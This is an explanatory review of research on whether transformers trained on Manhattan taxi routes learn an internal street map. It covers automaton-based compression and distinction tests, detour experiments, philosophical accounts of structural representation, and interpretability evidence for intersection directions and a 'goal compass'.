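# Do language models trained on routes learn a map?

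## What would count as an internal map, and what are the alternatives?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next item, or token, in a sequence. Tokens are usually words or pieces of words, but the method works on any sequence, and researchers have trained such models on game transcripts, proteins and driving directions. A model trained on driving directions is given many routes through a city, each a list of turns or places, but no street plan. If it then produces good routes of its own, it may have recovered the street network from the training routes, or it may have memorised which step usually follows which.

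A street network is a *graph*, made up of nodes (the intersections) and edges (the streets that directly connect two of them). A *trajectory*, or route, is a sequence of steps along the edges. Some routes are shortest paths, and others are random walks, which take a random legal step at each intersection. *Next-token training* gives the model the opening of a route, compares the probabilities it assigns to the next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. The training program repeats this across all the routes but never checks whether the model has learned the streets correctly.

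Most of the networks studied are transformers, which pass a sequence through a stack of layers. At each token, a transformer carries a vector of activations, called the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so it is the natural place to look for a map. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some fact, such as the current intersection, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they edit the activations, for example by replacing the pattern for one intersection with the pattern for another, and check whether the predicted turns change to match.

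These methods were applied to board games before they were applied to routes. Language models had already shown signs of learning legal chess moves from transcripts. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and five colleagues turned to Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but still far too many possible games to memorise. They trained a transformer on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board, and it learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy. They also found a fairly concise mapping from its activations to the state of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg studied the same eight-layer network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They point out that its training games consisted of random legal moves, so the data did not train it to win. Each token names the square where a disc is placed,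 but a move also flips other discs, so the network has to compute the board position from the sequence of moves.

### Tokens that name places and tokens that name turns

Whether a route model has to do the same depends on the notation. Take a town with six junctions and seven two-way streets:

```
A --- B --- C
|     |     |
D --- E --- F
```

A route from A to F can be written as a list of places (A, B, C, F) or as a list of directions (East, East, South). In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) wrote taxi routes through Manhattan the second way, giving the origin and destination and then only compass directions.

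With place tokens, the latest token is the current position, but with turn tokens the network has to work out the position from the whole route so far, since "East, South" ends at E for a taxi that left A and at F for one that left B. On a regular grid, it could do this by adding up the moves east and subtracting the moves west, and likewise for north and south. In a real city, with crooked streets and one-way stretches, it needs some record of where each street leads.

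A table of steps is therefore much more useful for place tokens than for turns. In the place data, only A, C and E follow B. Counting all such pairs gives a list of the streets, and a model that stores this list will never leave them. We learn very little from counting pairs of turns. After an East, the taxi may be at B, C, E or F. It can legally go South from two of these places and East from two, but it can go West from all four because every street runs both ways. Legal moves alone are weak evidence of a map, because a model that always followed East with West and West with East would make no illegal move after its first, yet would only go back and forth between two places.

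### Four accounts of a good route model

Suppose the training data contain shortest routes between all pairs of junctions except from A to F. There are 30 ordered pairs of position and goal. In Vafa and colleagues' data, such a pair is also the *state*, which is everything that determines which continuations are valid. The state includes the goal because a route may stop only there.

Three tests can distinguish the candidate models. The first requires the missing route from A to F. The second starts a taxi at E, heading for neighboring F, and forces it north to B. The third closes the street between E and F and requires a route from D to F. No training route covers a closure, so this test measures how much stored material has to change before the routes are correct.

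The least a model could store is *surface statistics*, meaning how often each turn followed the previous one or two turns. A model with only these statistics cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom row, so it produces illegal turns on all three tests.

A *transition table* lists the 14 one-way steps (at A, East leads to B, and so on). It keeps the taxi on the streets everywhere if the model also tracks the taxi's position, but no entry includes a goal, so the taxi reaches its destination only by luck.

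A *position–goal table* stores the next step for each pair of position and goal. For a taxi at B bound for F, for example, the next step is either C or E. Such a table is a much stronger rival to a map than it may look. It can handle the forced detour because it has an entry for B and F, but if the taxi is pushed one junction further west, to A, it reaches the blank entry. The closure causes more errors. It makes at least three entries wrong, and as many as nine if the table stored the route through the closed road whenever several routes were equally short. If only the entry at E is corrected, so that the taxi goes north to B, an old entry at B may send it straight back.

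A *map with a way of using it* stores the six junctions and seven streets, plus a procedure for finding routes. One such procedure numbers each junction by the fewest streets between it and the goal, so C and E get 1, B and D get 2, and A gets 3. The taxi then always moves to a junction with a lower number. For the closure, the closed street is removed from the map and the procedure runs again. C now gets 1, B gets 2, A and E get 3, and D gets 4, so the taxi still reaches the goal from D.

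| Account | Stored on the grid | Unseen pair, A to F | Forced detour, E to B | Street E–F closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface statistics (turn tokens) | Counts of recent turns | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Transition table | 14 one-way steps | Legal, arrives by luck | Legal, arrives by luck | Legal after two deletions, arrives by luck |
| Position–goal table | 29 of 30 next steps | Fails | Passes | Fails until three to nine entries change |
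| Map with search | 6 nodes, 7 edges, a procedure | Passes | Passes | Passes after one deletion |

Testing a model on an unseen pair is harder than the grid suggests, because leaving a pair out as origin and destination does not keep it out of the table. A route from A to F by way of B also supplies the right step from B to F. On the grid, 22 of the 30 pairs form the last part of some longer shortest route. Size does not rule out a table either. Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets in Vafa and colleagues' graph, would need nearly 21 million entries, but their smallest training set has 120 million tokens. That is more than five tokens per entry on average, though real traffic would spread them very unevenly.

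A network can also have a map and still fail to reach the goal. It might represent all seven streets but always take the legal turn that points most nearly at the goal. With E–F closed, a taxi at E goes north to B. From B the goal lies to the southeast, so south looks as good as east, and the taxi may go back and forth between B and E forever. Representing the streets, keeping track of position and choosing among legal moves are different capacities, and a network may have one without the others. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) bases its whole approach on separating them.

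### Where a list of steps ends and a map begins

In the table above, the transition table and the map contain the same seven streets. They differ in whether anything puts the entries together, and philosophers have argued over the same question about rats. Place cells, which are neurons in a rat's hippocampus, each fire at a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. Camp (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Function by Nicholas Shea*, describes three mechanisms that could plan routes with such cells. The first scans a list of pairwise transitions and chains them together. The second replays routes the rat has travelled and splices them where they meet. In the third, activation spreads from the starting cell through all its neighbours until it reaches the goal.

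Camp grants that in one sense the three are computationally equivalent. They fail in different ways, though. A scan can miss a route or miscopy a step, and spreading activation is less prone to those errors. Shea's reply, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, uses the term "cognitive map" more strictly, applying it only to spreading activation. A list does not represent space by its structure, because each entry is like a separate little sentence. Replay does, but only on a small scale.

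Shea's standard seems too high for route models. The question is whether the model recovered the streets and uses them, and a list that some mechanism chains into new routes would be enough to show that. So an internal map here means a representation of nodes and edges inside a model that its predictions depend on. A list used only one step at a time does not qualify. The grid tests cannot distinguish a chained list from spreading activation if both run without errors, so telling them apart would require examining the model's activations.

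### Correspondence and use

That definition depends on what "represents" means. Philosophers who explain representation by shared structure generally require both correspondence and use. Correspondence means that internal items can be paired with places so that a relation holds between two items exactly when a street connects the two places. This requirement is easy to meet on its own. We could label any six artificial neurons A to F and define "linked" to cover the seven pairs that match the seven streets. The correspondence would be perfect but would explain nothing, which is why use is also required. Shea (2014), in *Exploitable isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that an isomorphism (a one-to-one correspondence that preserves relations) can help to fix what a system represents only if the system uses it, and so only if it is usable.

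Williams (2025) gives two conditions for use in a paper on text-only models, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation. Neurons might differ slightly in colour in a way that happens to mirror something outside, but nothing in a brain reacts to the colour of neurons. Second, success must depend on the match with this particular outside structure rather than another. On this second condition, Williams sees a serious rival explanation, which is that a model's internal layout may match the statistics of language about the world, and match the world only because the language does.

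In route models, one alternative to an internal map is a record of which junctions often follow each other in the training routes. Those junctions are mostly neighbours, so the record would resemble a street plan. Williams proposes editing the model's activations to match the map or the record more or less closely, adjusting each match separately, and comparing the effects on performance. This works only where the two differ, so in a city, the streets to examine would be those that the training routes almost never take.

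Williams holds that a model's training history determines what counts as success for it. Next-token training reinforces probable continuations, so by that standard a model trained on random walks succeeds when it produces a wandering route, and a late arrival is not evidence that it lacks a map.

### Definitions of a world model

Much of the literature uses the wider term *world model*, for a learned representation of an environment's states and the rules for moving between them. Usage is loose; *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term still lacks a precise definition. The most careful attempt at a testable one comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. An observation function α turns the world W into the input X. The early layers, f₁, turn the input into activations Z, and the remaining layers turn those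 into output. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

For a taxi, φ keeps only the current intersection, and g can be a linear probe. The equation then requires the probe's output to match the taxi's actual intersection to a good approximation. Both functions have to be simple for the definition to mean anything, because a complicated enough g could compute the position itself.

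Further conditions remove trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function extracts it from the raw input. Place tokens fail this condition for position, since the last token is the position. A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function extracts it from the output. The six-junction town fails this condition because each junction has its own set of legal turns, so a simple function could extract the position from the output of a model trained on random walks. Manhattan does not have this problem, because its intersections share a limited number of such sets (104 for the 4,516 that Beckmann and colleagues examined). A *causal* world model predicts how some aspect of the output changes under intervention, and a *local* one holds for only part of the world's states.

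The definition covers states and leaves the effects of actions to later work. A network that tracked the current junction would therefore satisfy it, even if it didn't represent where any street leads and so had no map.

Vafa and colleagues define success by behaviour. A model recovers the world if, after every valid sequence, it gives positive probability to exactly the valid continuations, though in practice they use a small threshold instead of zero. Li and colleagues reject perfect performance as a criterion. They argue that a program could predict every board state in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A network whose activations represent every intersection faithfully but which makes illegal turns on unusual routes fails the behavioural definition but can still meet the internal one. Beckmann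 and colleagues contend that one of the taxi models is such a network.

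## Do models trained on taxi routes behave as if they had a street map?

Vafa and colleagues designed tests that need only a model's token probabilities and a correct street map to check them against. Their taxi models made almost no illegal turns on ordinary routes, and usually found the shortest route between origins and destinations that were never paired in training. But the models did badly on stricter tests. An old theorem about automata explains how both results can hold.

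### The city as an automaton

Vafa and colleagues treat the city as a *deterministic finite automaton*, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for every combination of state and token. Each state is a pair of current intersection and destination. The tokens are eight compass directions and a marker that ends the route. If a street leaves the intersection in the named direction, the taxi moves along it. Otherwise, the automaton enters a permanent reject state. The end marker is legal only at the destination. Some real intersections allow a turn only for traffic coming from one side. The street graph represents each of these as several nodes, so that the current node always determines which turns are legal.

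A street leads to the same place wherever the taxi is going, so 9,846 streets determine all the movements between these nearly 21 million pairs. A table with an entry for each pair would be more than 2,000 times as long as the list of streets, but the taxi models have room for it. The smaller models have about four parameters per entry, and the larger ones have about seventy.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the automaton, meaning it accepts exactly the valid continuations of every route, if and only if it always accepts exactly the valid next tokens. A model accepts a continuation if it gives each of its tokens a probability above zero. One direction of the proof is immediate, since a single token is itself a short continuation. For the other direction, suppose the model is right about every next token. It then accepts any valid continuation, because each token is valid at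 the point where it comes, and rejects any invalid continuation at its first invalid token.

The equivalence holds only for a model that is never wrong. It does not guarantee that a model which is nearly always right has nearly recovered the automaton, so it does not by itself justify the usual test, in which researchers feed a model the openings of real routes and count how often its most probable next token is legal.

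Vafa and colleagues use a game they call *cumulative Connect-4* to show how large the gap can be. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for *n* discs, until the board is full, even if somebody gets four in a row. A move is illegal only if the column is already full. A model that gives every column a probability of 1/7 at every move uses no information about the board. With *n* = 1,000, each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so the share of boards with no full column is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%, and any move the model makes on those boards is legal.

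### Telling two states apart

It takes a long enough sequence of moves, not just one, to expose this model. The *Myhill–Nerode theorem*, which John Myhill and Anil Nerode published in the late 1950s, generalises this. Two sequences are equivalent if the same continuations are valid after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise a language exactly when sequences fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. So for any two different states of that automaton, some continuation, not necessarily a short one, is valid from one and invalid from the other.

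In the six-junction town from the previous section (A, B and C above D, E and F), two taxis are at B, one bound for F and the other for D. Both can go west, east or south, and the same turns take them to the same place, so only the end marker can distinguish them. "East, South, end" is valid for the taxi bound for F and invalid for the one bound for D, and no continuation shorter than these three tokens distinguishes them.

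The *Myhill–Nerode interior* of the pair contains the continuations that are valid from both states, such as "East, South". The *Myhill–Nerode boundary* contains the continuations that are valid from the first state but not the second, each cut off at the first token the second state doesn't allow. "East, South, end" and "South, East, end" are both in the boundary. The interior can be very large. Vafa and colleagues give two Connect-4 boards that share about 8.8 × 10²⁷ valid sequences of 29 moves, although their shortest boundary sequence has four moves.

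Their metrics compare the true boundary with the one implied by a model's probabilities. Write *W(q)* for the valid continuations from state *q*, and *M(s)* for the continuations that the model accepts after route *s*. Let *s₁* and *s₂* be routes leading to states *q₁* and *q₂*. The true boundary is *B*, and the model's boundary, *Bₘ*, contains the shortest continuations that the model accepts after *s₁* but not after *s₂*. Then, with a backslash for "in the first set but not in the second":

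recall = |*B* ∩ (*M(s₁)* \ *M(s₂)*)| / |*B*|

precision = |*Bₘ* ∩ (*W(q₁)* \ *W(q₂)*)| / |*Bₘ*|

The *distinction* test uses two states that differ. Recall is the share of the real differences between them that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts everything after every sequence, so it shows no differences between states and its recall is zero.

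In the *compression* test, the two routes lead to the same state, so any difference the model makes between them is an error. Recall doesn't apply because there are no real differences to find. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

Such an error could occur in the small town if two taxis travelling from A to C took unusual routes to E, one going south then east and the other east then south. From E, both can finish with "North, East, end" or "East, North, end". Suppose the model gives North a probability of 0.40 after the first route but only 0.004 after the second, perhaps because training routes seldom went south and then straight back north. If 0.01 is the lowest probability that counts as acceptance, the model accepts North after the first route and rejects it after the second. Its boundary then contains North while the true boundary is empty, so the score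 for this pair is zero. The model has still made no illegal move, and if its most probable next turn was East both times, the usual test would count two correct answers.

In Manhattan the full boundaries are too big to compute, so Vafa and colleagues use samples. To test compression, they pick a random state, choose a length, and walk backwards from the state twice to get two different routes of that length. They sample 30 complete continuations of the first route from the model, then check the probability the model gives each token when the same continuations follow the second route. The model fails on that pair of routes if any token has a probability of 0.01 or less. To test distinction, they sample pairs of different states and build the true boundary from all five-token continuations.

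### Three sets of routes

The taxi records, from January to March 2014, supplied only the pickup and drop-off points. Vafa and colleagues matched these to the nearest intersections and computed the routes themselves, so their models were never trained on the routes drivers actually took.

One dataset contains the *shortest path* by distance for each trip, with 2.9 million routes and 120 million tokens. A second contains *noisy shortest paths*, which imitate the effect of traffic. Each street gets a random delay, on average as large as the street's length, and the routes are recomputed under 50 different sets of delays. This dataset has 31 million routes and 1.7 billion tokens. A third contains *random walks*, which do not use the taxi trips. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes between 3 and 100 random legal steps. There are 91 million walks, with 4.7 billion tokens.

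The models follow the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Vafa and colleagues trained a network of 89 million parameters and one of 1.5 billion on each dataset, starting from random weights, and analysed whichever predicted held-out routes better. They used the small network for shortest paths and the large one for noisy paths and random walks. They trained the random-walk model for one pass through its data and the noisy-path model for five.

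### Good routes, poor scores

When given pairs of origins and destinations that were not in the training data, all three models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model's routes were the true shortest path 97% of the time, and 94% of the noisy-path model's routes were the shortest under one of the 50 sets of delays.

A position–goal table with few gaps would match these impressive numbers, because longer training routes can supply the steps for a missing pair, as they could in the small town.

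The usual diagnostics also came out well. Vafa and colleagues checked whether each model's top next token was legal, and trained a linear probe to read the taxi's current intersection from the last layer. Their own metrics gave a different picture:

| Model | Legal next token | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
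| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street plan | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The scores of 1.00 for legal tokens are rounded, and no trained model was perfect. Beckmann and colleagues later reran the compression test on the same three models and got 0.101, 0.054 and 0.524, so the low scores are reproducible. A transformer can score well on this test, since one trained on random games of Othello scored 0.98.

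The two models trained on efficient routes fail both the compression and distinction tests. They treat equivalent routes differently, and when two taxis are in different states, they identify only a fifth to a quarter of the continuations that should tell them apart. These results are surprising given a probe accuracy above 90%. They may differ because the probe was tested on routes like those in training, whereas the compression and distinction tests use routes from random walks. A random walk is rarely the beginning of a shortest path, so the training data largely don't determine what should follow one. A model that predicted those data perfectly could therefore still fail the tests.

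The metrics also count an unlikely turn as a rejected one. A shortest route never goes around the block, so a model trained on shortest routes is likely to give a turn that leads around the block a probability below 0.01, even if it represents the street correctly. For these two models, low distinction recall may partly reflect the kind of routes they were trained on.

That explanation does not apply to the random-walk model. In a random walk, the chance of each next turn depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of steps taken so far. The two routes in a compression pair have the same length. A perfect predictor of the random-walk data would therefore give them identical continuations and score 1.00, but the trained model scored 0.50.

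A model that scores 0.50 could still treat the two routes in a pair alike nearly all the time, because the test is very strict. Thirty continuations of, say, 60 tokens contain 1,800 tokens, and the model fails the pair if its probability for any one of them falls below the threshold. If that happened at random on just one token in 2,600, the model would fail about half its pairs. Real slips surely come in clusters, so this is only an illustration. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next token, the random-walk model scored 100%, so its disagreements appear further along the continuations.

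The high distinction scores need a similar qualification. Two states drawn at random almost always have the taxi in different places, and five tokens are seldom enough to reach a destination. The random-walk model's recall of 1.00 therefore shows that it distinguishes places by the streets around them, but provides little evidence about whether it distinguishes destinations.

### Forced turns

If these scores reflect something real, they should predict trouble when a taxi leaves its planned route. In the detour test, Vafa and colleagues let each model choose its most probable turn at every step, but with a fixed probability they overruled it. A *random detour* substitutes a randomly chosen legal turn, and an *adversarial detour* substitutes the legal turn that the model considered least likely. They made sure that a route to the destination of under 100 moves always remained. The table gives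 the share of routes that were valid, by the chance of a detour at each step:

| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
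| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

In the 1% column, about a third of the shortest-path model's routes should have met a detour, because they average about 38 turns and each turn had a 1% chance of one. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount. The standard errors imply only about 100 routes in each cell, so the exact figures are uncertain, but one forced turn usually seems to have been enough to make a route invalid.

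Press coverage has described this experiment imprecisely. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) quotes Vafa as saying that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. The paper's experiment did not close any streets. The figure matches the shortest-path model's score with 1% random detours, which was 0.67 in an earlier version of the paper and 0.69 in the final one. The article also reports that detours made all the navigation models fail, but the random-walk model still completed 97% of its routes when half its turns were random.

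The difference matters because only a closure would reveal that a model relies on a position–goal table, as it did in the small town. With forced turns, a model with a complete table and correct tracking of its position would score 1.00 in every cell above, and so would a model with a map and a search procedure. The test does show that the shortest-path and noisy-path models had neither of these working away from their usual routes.

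The random-walk model falls short by less, and too little training may explain part of the gap. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a standard next-token transformer on the same random walks, making six passes through the data because performance had not levelled off after one. Their model scored 0.65 on compression, compared with 0.50 for the original. When random detours replaced the model's choice 75% of the time, 85% of its routes were valid, compared with 74% for the original. Both results are still well short of what the true street plan would score.

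### Drawing the streets that a model implies

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the city that each model's routes imply. They sampled 6,400 pairs of origin and destination, generated a route for each, and passed the routes to a reconstruction algorithm. The algorithm starts with Manhattan's intersections in their true places and no streets, then follows each route token by token:

1. If the drawing already has a street leaving the current intersection in the named direction, the algorithm follows it.
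2. If it has none but the real city does, the algorithm adds the real street.
3. If the real city has none either, the algorithm invents a street to some intersection nearby. It picks the one from which the most subsequent tokens make sense.

An intersection may have at most four outgoing streets, no two in the same compass direction, and no street may be longer than half a mile. Vafa and colleagues also tried looser limits of eight streets and one mile. The procedure favors the model because it draws real streets for as long as it can, but the drawing for the random-walk model still contained many invented streets. Some ran in a different direction from their label, such as a street marked northwest that ran east, and others passed over other streets like flyovers. Under the tightest limits, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes into any single drawing.

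These pairs were harder than the ones in the ordinary tests because Vafa and colleagues drew them from the whole city, regardless of which trips had been common in training. The share of valid routes fell from above 95% to between 65% and 80%, depending on the model. When they repeated the exercise with 50,000 routes between the usual kinds of endpoints, more than 95% were valid, but the errors still produced incoherent maps.

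Occasional errors alone might explain a messy drawing, since the algorithm turns each error into a permanent street. To check this, the researchers took routes from the true street plan and corrupted them at the model's own error rate. For the comparison with the random-walk model, they gave each route a 20% chance of having one of its directions relabelled at random. The resulting drawing was much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's was, so they concluded that the model did not simply have a good map and make transcription errors.

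That conclusion is right about transcription errors, but the control covers only one kind of mistake. After a relabelled turn, the rest of the route is still correct, so the algorithm can usually fit it to the map by inventing one street to the neighbouring intersection where the taxi really went. A model with a perfect map could also lose track of where the taxi is. It would then produce turns that suit some other intersection, and the algorithm would draw a street to wherever those turns happened to fit, creating flyovers. The control therefore cannot distinguish a model with a bad map from one that has a good map but loses track of the taxi's position.

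### What the tests take for granted

All the compression and distinction scores depend on where one puts the line between accepting a token and rejecting it. A trained network gives every token some probability, so a threshold of zero would make it accept everything. Vafa and colleagues used 0.01 and reported what happens to the random-walk model elsewhere:

| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
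|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

(The 0.46 comes from a smaller sample than the 0.50 above.) At a lower threshold, the model accepts more continuations after both routes, so it produces fewer false differences between them. At one in a million, it accepts so many that it also misses true differences. Vafa and colleagues correctly stress that no threshold gives a perfect result on all three measures, but at 0.0001 the random-walk model comes fairly close. A reader who saw only that row would probably describe the model as having a good map with some faults. The models trained on efficient routes do not come close at any threshold. Their distinction precision stays between 0.29 and 0.48.

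In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call the threshold "ad hoc" and do without one. They play chess against a model, making only legal moves themselves, and look for a game in which the model's next move is illegal. A *sound* model always follows the rules, so one such game proves that the model is not sound. Soundness is a weaker standard than recovery, since a sound model may ignore many legal moves. They defend it with a 1967 result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can learn from samples alone to generate all the valid sequences and no others, even for the languages of finite automata.

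None of their 24 chess models was sound. They also found that adversarial detours are a rather weak attack. Against a next-token model trained on ten million random games, playing the move the model considered least likely, as adversarial detours do, forced an illegal reply in 52% of games, while playing the move that made an illegal reply most probable forced one in 97%. If taxi models are similar, the random-walk model's 51% under the heaviest adversarial detours is not its worst case.

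The metrics also require the world to be a known finite automaton, so that researchers can compute the true boundary and find different routes to the same state. Manhattan's street plan meets this requirement. Many things people would like language models to learn, in biology for instance, do not, and Vafa and colleagues name this as their main limitation. The tests also need access to token probabilities. For large language models available only through a company's interface, Vafa and colleagues had to ask in words whether a continuation was allowed, using puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, so a model can give good answers and inconsistent judgements outside navigation too.

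### Which part failed?

Vafa takes the taxi results as evidence that the models had no stable conception of the city. In Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), he describes the AI as "essentially reconstructing the map every time you take a turn". On this view, the model has memorised a great many rules that usually agree but sometimes conflict.

The outputs fit that description, but they also fit others. Suppose a taxi at E in the small town turns south, where there is no street. The network may represent a street that does not exist. It may represent all seven streets correctly but place the taxi at B, where south is legal. Or it may have both the streets and the position right, while a weaker trace of B still raises the probability of South. The output token is the same in all three cases. A longer route might offer hints, since a taxi that is only misplaced should make later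 turns that fit the position the network has given it. But those turns also depend on how the network updates that position, which we cannot see from the outputs either.

Beckmann and colleagues therefore examined the random-walk model's activations on 146 pairs of routes from the compression test, including 94 pairs on which the model had failed. In every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the activations at the end of each route.

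## Is there a street map inside the taxi model?

Beckmann and colleagues found those positions mainly by averaging activations in the random-walk model, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. In work published in September 2026, they concluded that the model does represent Manhattan's streets and makes illegal turns mostly because it loses track of the taxi's location.

### A direction for each intersection

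Take junction E in the six-junction town (A, B and C above D, E and F). To find a network's representation of E, we can run the network on many routes and record the residual stream at one layer whenever the taxi is there. The recordings differ because the taxis came by different ways and have different goals. Averaging them cancels most of these differences and leaves a typical pattern for E, written *c*(E). Much of that pattern is the same at every junction, so we also average the recordings from all junctions, which gives *c̄*, and subtract:

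*u*(E) = *c*(E) − *c̄*

This *difference in means* has one number per dimension, so it defines a direction in the space of activations.

Beckmann and colleagues located a taxi by choosing the intersection whose average activations were closest to the model's current ones. At layer 18, this method was correct for 99.7% of about 202,000 positions on new rides, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. On a separate set of rides, it was at least 90% accurate for 99.6% of intersections and 78% accurate for the worst one.

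They then tested whether the network uses these directions, with an edit they call *teleportation*. Suppose a taxi in the small town is bound for E and has just gone south from A to D. Its next turn should be East. The edit subtracts the direction for D from the activations and adds the direction for B, which is one step north of E. If the network uses these directions, it should now choose South, even though no street runs south from D.

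For 94.0% of the 4,202 Manhattan intersections that could be tested, the edit worked in more than half of the available scenes. In a sample of 200 scenes, the network chose the predicted turn 93.0% of the time. It did so 8.0% of the time when the edit used the directions of random intersections instead, and never without an edit. Directions from the trained probe reached 59.0% at best, although the probe identified positions almost as well. A pattern that reliably identifies a position is therefore not always the one that later layers respond to.

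These scenes are easy because the taxi has made one move and is one step from its goal. They show that the representation affects the next turn, but not that it still works sixty moves into a ride.

### Where the streets lead

A map also needs connections between intersections. Beckmann and colleagues applied the network's output stage to each intersection's average, as if it were the final layer's result, and recovered the complete set of legal turns for 99.4% of intersections. Guessing the most common set every time would be right for 9.6%. But the set of legal turns doesn't include where each turn leads, so they ran two further tests.

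In the *steering test*, the researchers replaced most of a short prompt's activations with averages, so that the prompt no longer described a particular ride. They added the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move such as East, and checked which of 4,516 intersection directions grew most in response. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

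The *street probe* works on ordinary rides. Beckmann and colleagues trained eight linear probes, one for each compass direction, to predict which intersection a turn would reach. They fitted the probes at three quarters of the intersections and tested them at the rest. The probes were right 89.2% of the time, including for turns the taxi did not take. When the researchers shuffled the answers, the probes were right 0.03% of the time.

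The steering test is the more important result because it intervenes on the network, but it is also less stable. When Beckmann and colleagues trained a narrower network on the same kind of data, its top-five score on this test fell from 59.3% to 32.2% later in training, while the street probe improved from 72.4% to 82.6%. They suggest that the network had come to rely on several past positions, which the artificial prompt does not supply. That is plausible, but the causal evidence for streets is still weaker than the evidence for intersections.

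Some of the street probe's success may also come from geography. A probe that shifted the taxi's position one block east and picked the nearest candidate would often be right without any record of the street. The activations do contain the location information needed for this. A linear readout from the intersection directions predicted latitude and longitude at intersections it was not fitted on, accounting for 98.8% of the variation in each (R² = 0.988).

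An untrained network of the same design scored 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude, which is surprisingly high for random weights. A likely reason is that rides to neighbouring intersections tend to start in the same parts of the city, and even random weights preserve some of that pattern. Li and colleagues warn that simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear model of geography, so finding one inside a network does not show that the network learned it. Here the gap between 0.534 and 0.988 suggests that training added a great deal. However, Beckmann and colleagues do not show that the network uses the coordinates in this form.

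### Keeping track of the taxi

A network could find the taxi's position by updating an earlier position with the latest turn, instead of working it out from the whole route at every turn. Transformers can do this through *attention*, the mechanism that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Beckmann and colleagues kept the current token from reading position information at past moves, but left the origin and the latest move unchanged. On rides of about 30 moves, the accuracy of locating the taxi fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. Keeping the most recent past position raised it to 60.0%, keeping six gave 91.7%, and keeping twenty gave 99.2%. Removing a random part of the activations of the same size had no effect. So the network mostly updates its recent positions, and uses a window of them rather than only the last. Older positions in the window can help correct mistakes.

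### The goal compass

Knowing the legal turns is no help in choosing among them. For that, the network has what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, a two-dimensional plane in the activations that encodes the direction in which the destination lies. To find it, they first subtracted each intersection's own average, so that the taxi's position would not affect the result. They then sorted the activations into 16 groups by the true bearing of the goal and averaged each group. If *m*₁ to *m*₁₆ are these averages after centring, and θ₁ to θ₁₆ the bearings, the two axes of the plane are

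*v*(cos) = Σ cos(θᵢ) *m*ᵢ and *v*(sin) = Σ sin(θᵢ) *m*ᵢ.

The angle of the current activations within this plane gives the bearing of the goal, with a median error of 18.1° on new rides. When the researchers set the angle at every move, the taxi travelled in the chosen direction, again with a median error of about 18°. An error as low as about 1° was possible on the street grid.

Removing the plane greatly reduced the model's ability to reach distant goals but barely affected its ability to make legal moves. Among taxis that started 18 to 32 moves from the goal, the share that reached it fell from 94% to 23%, but more than 99% of moves remained legal. Removing a random plane instead left the share at 94%. Of the taxis that started three to six moves away, 68% still arrived with the plane removed. Some of those probably reached the goal by chance, since a ride counted as a success if it passed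 through the goal at any time in 128 moves.

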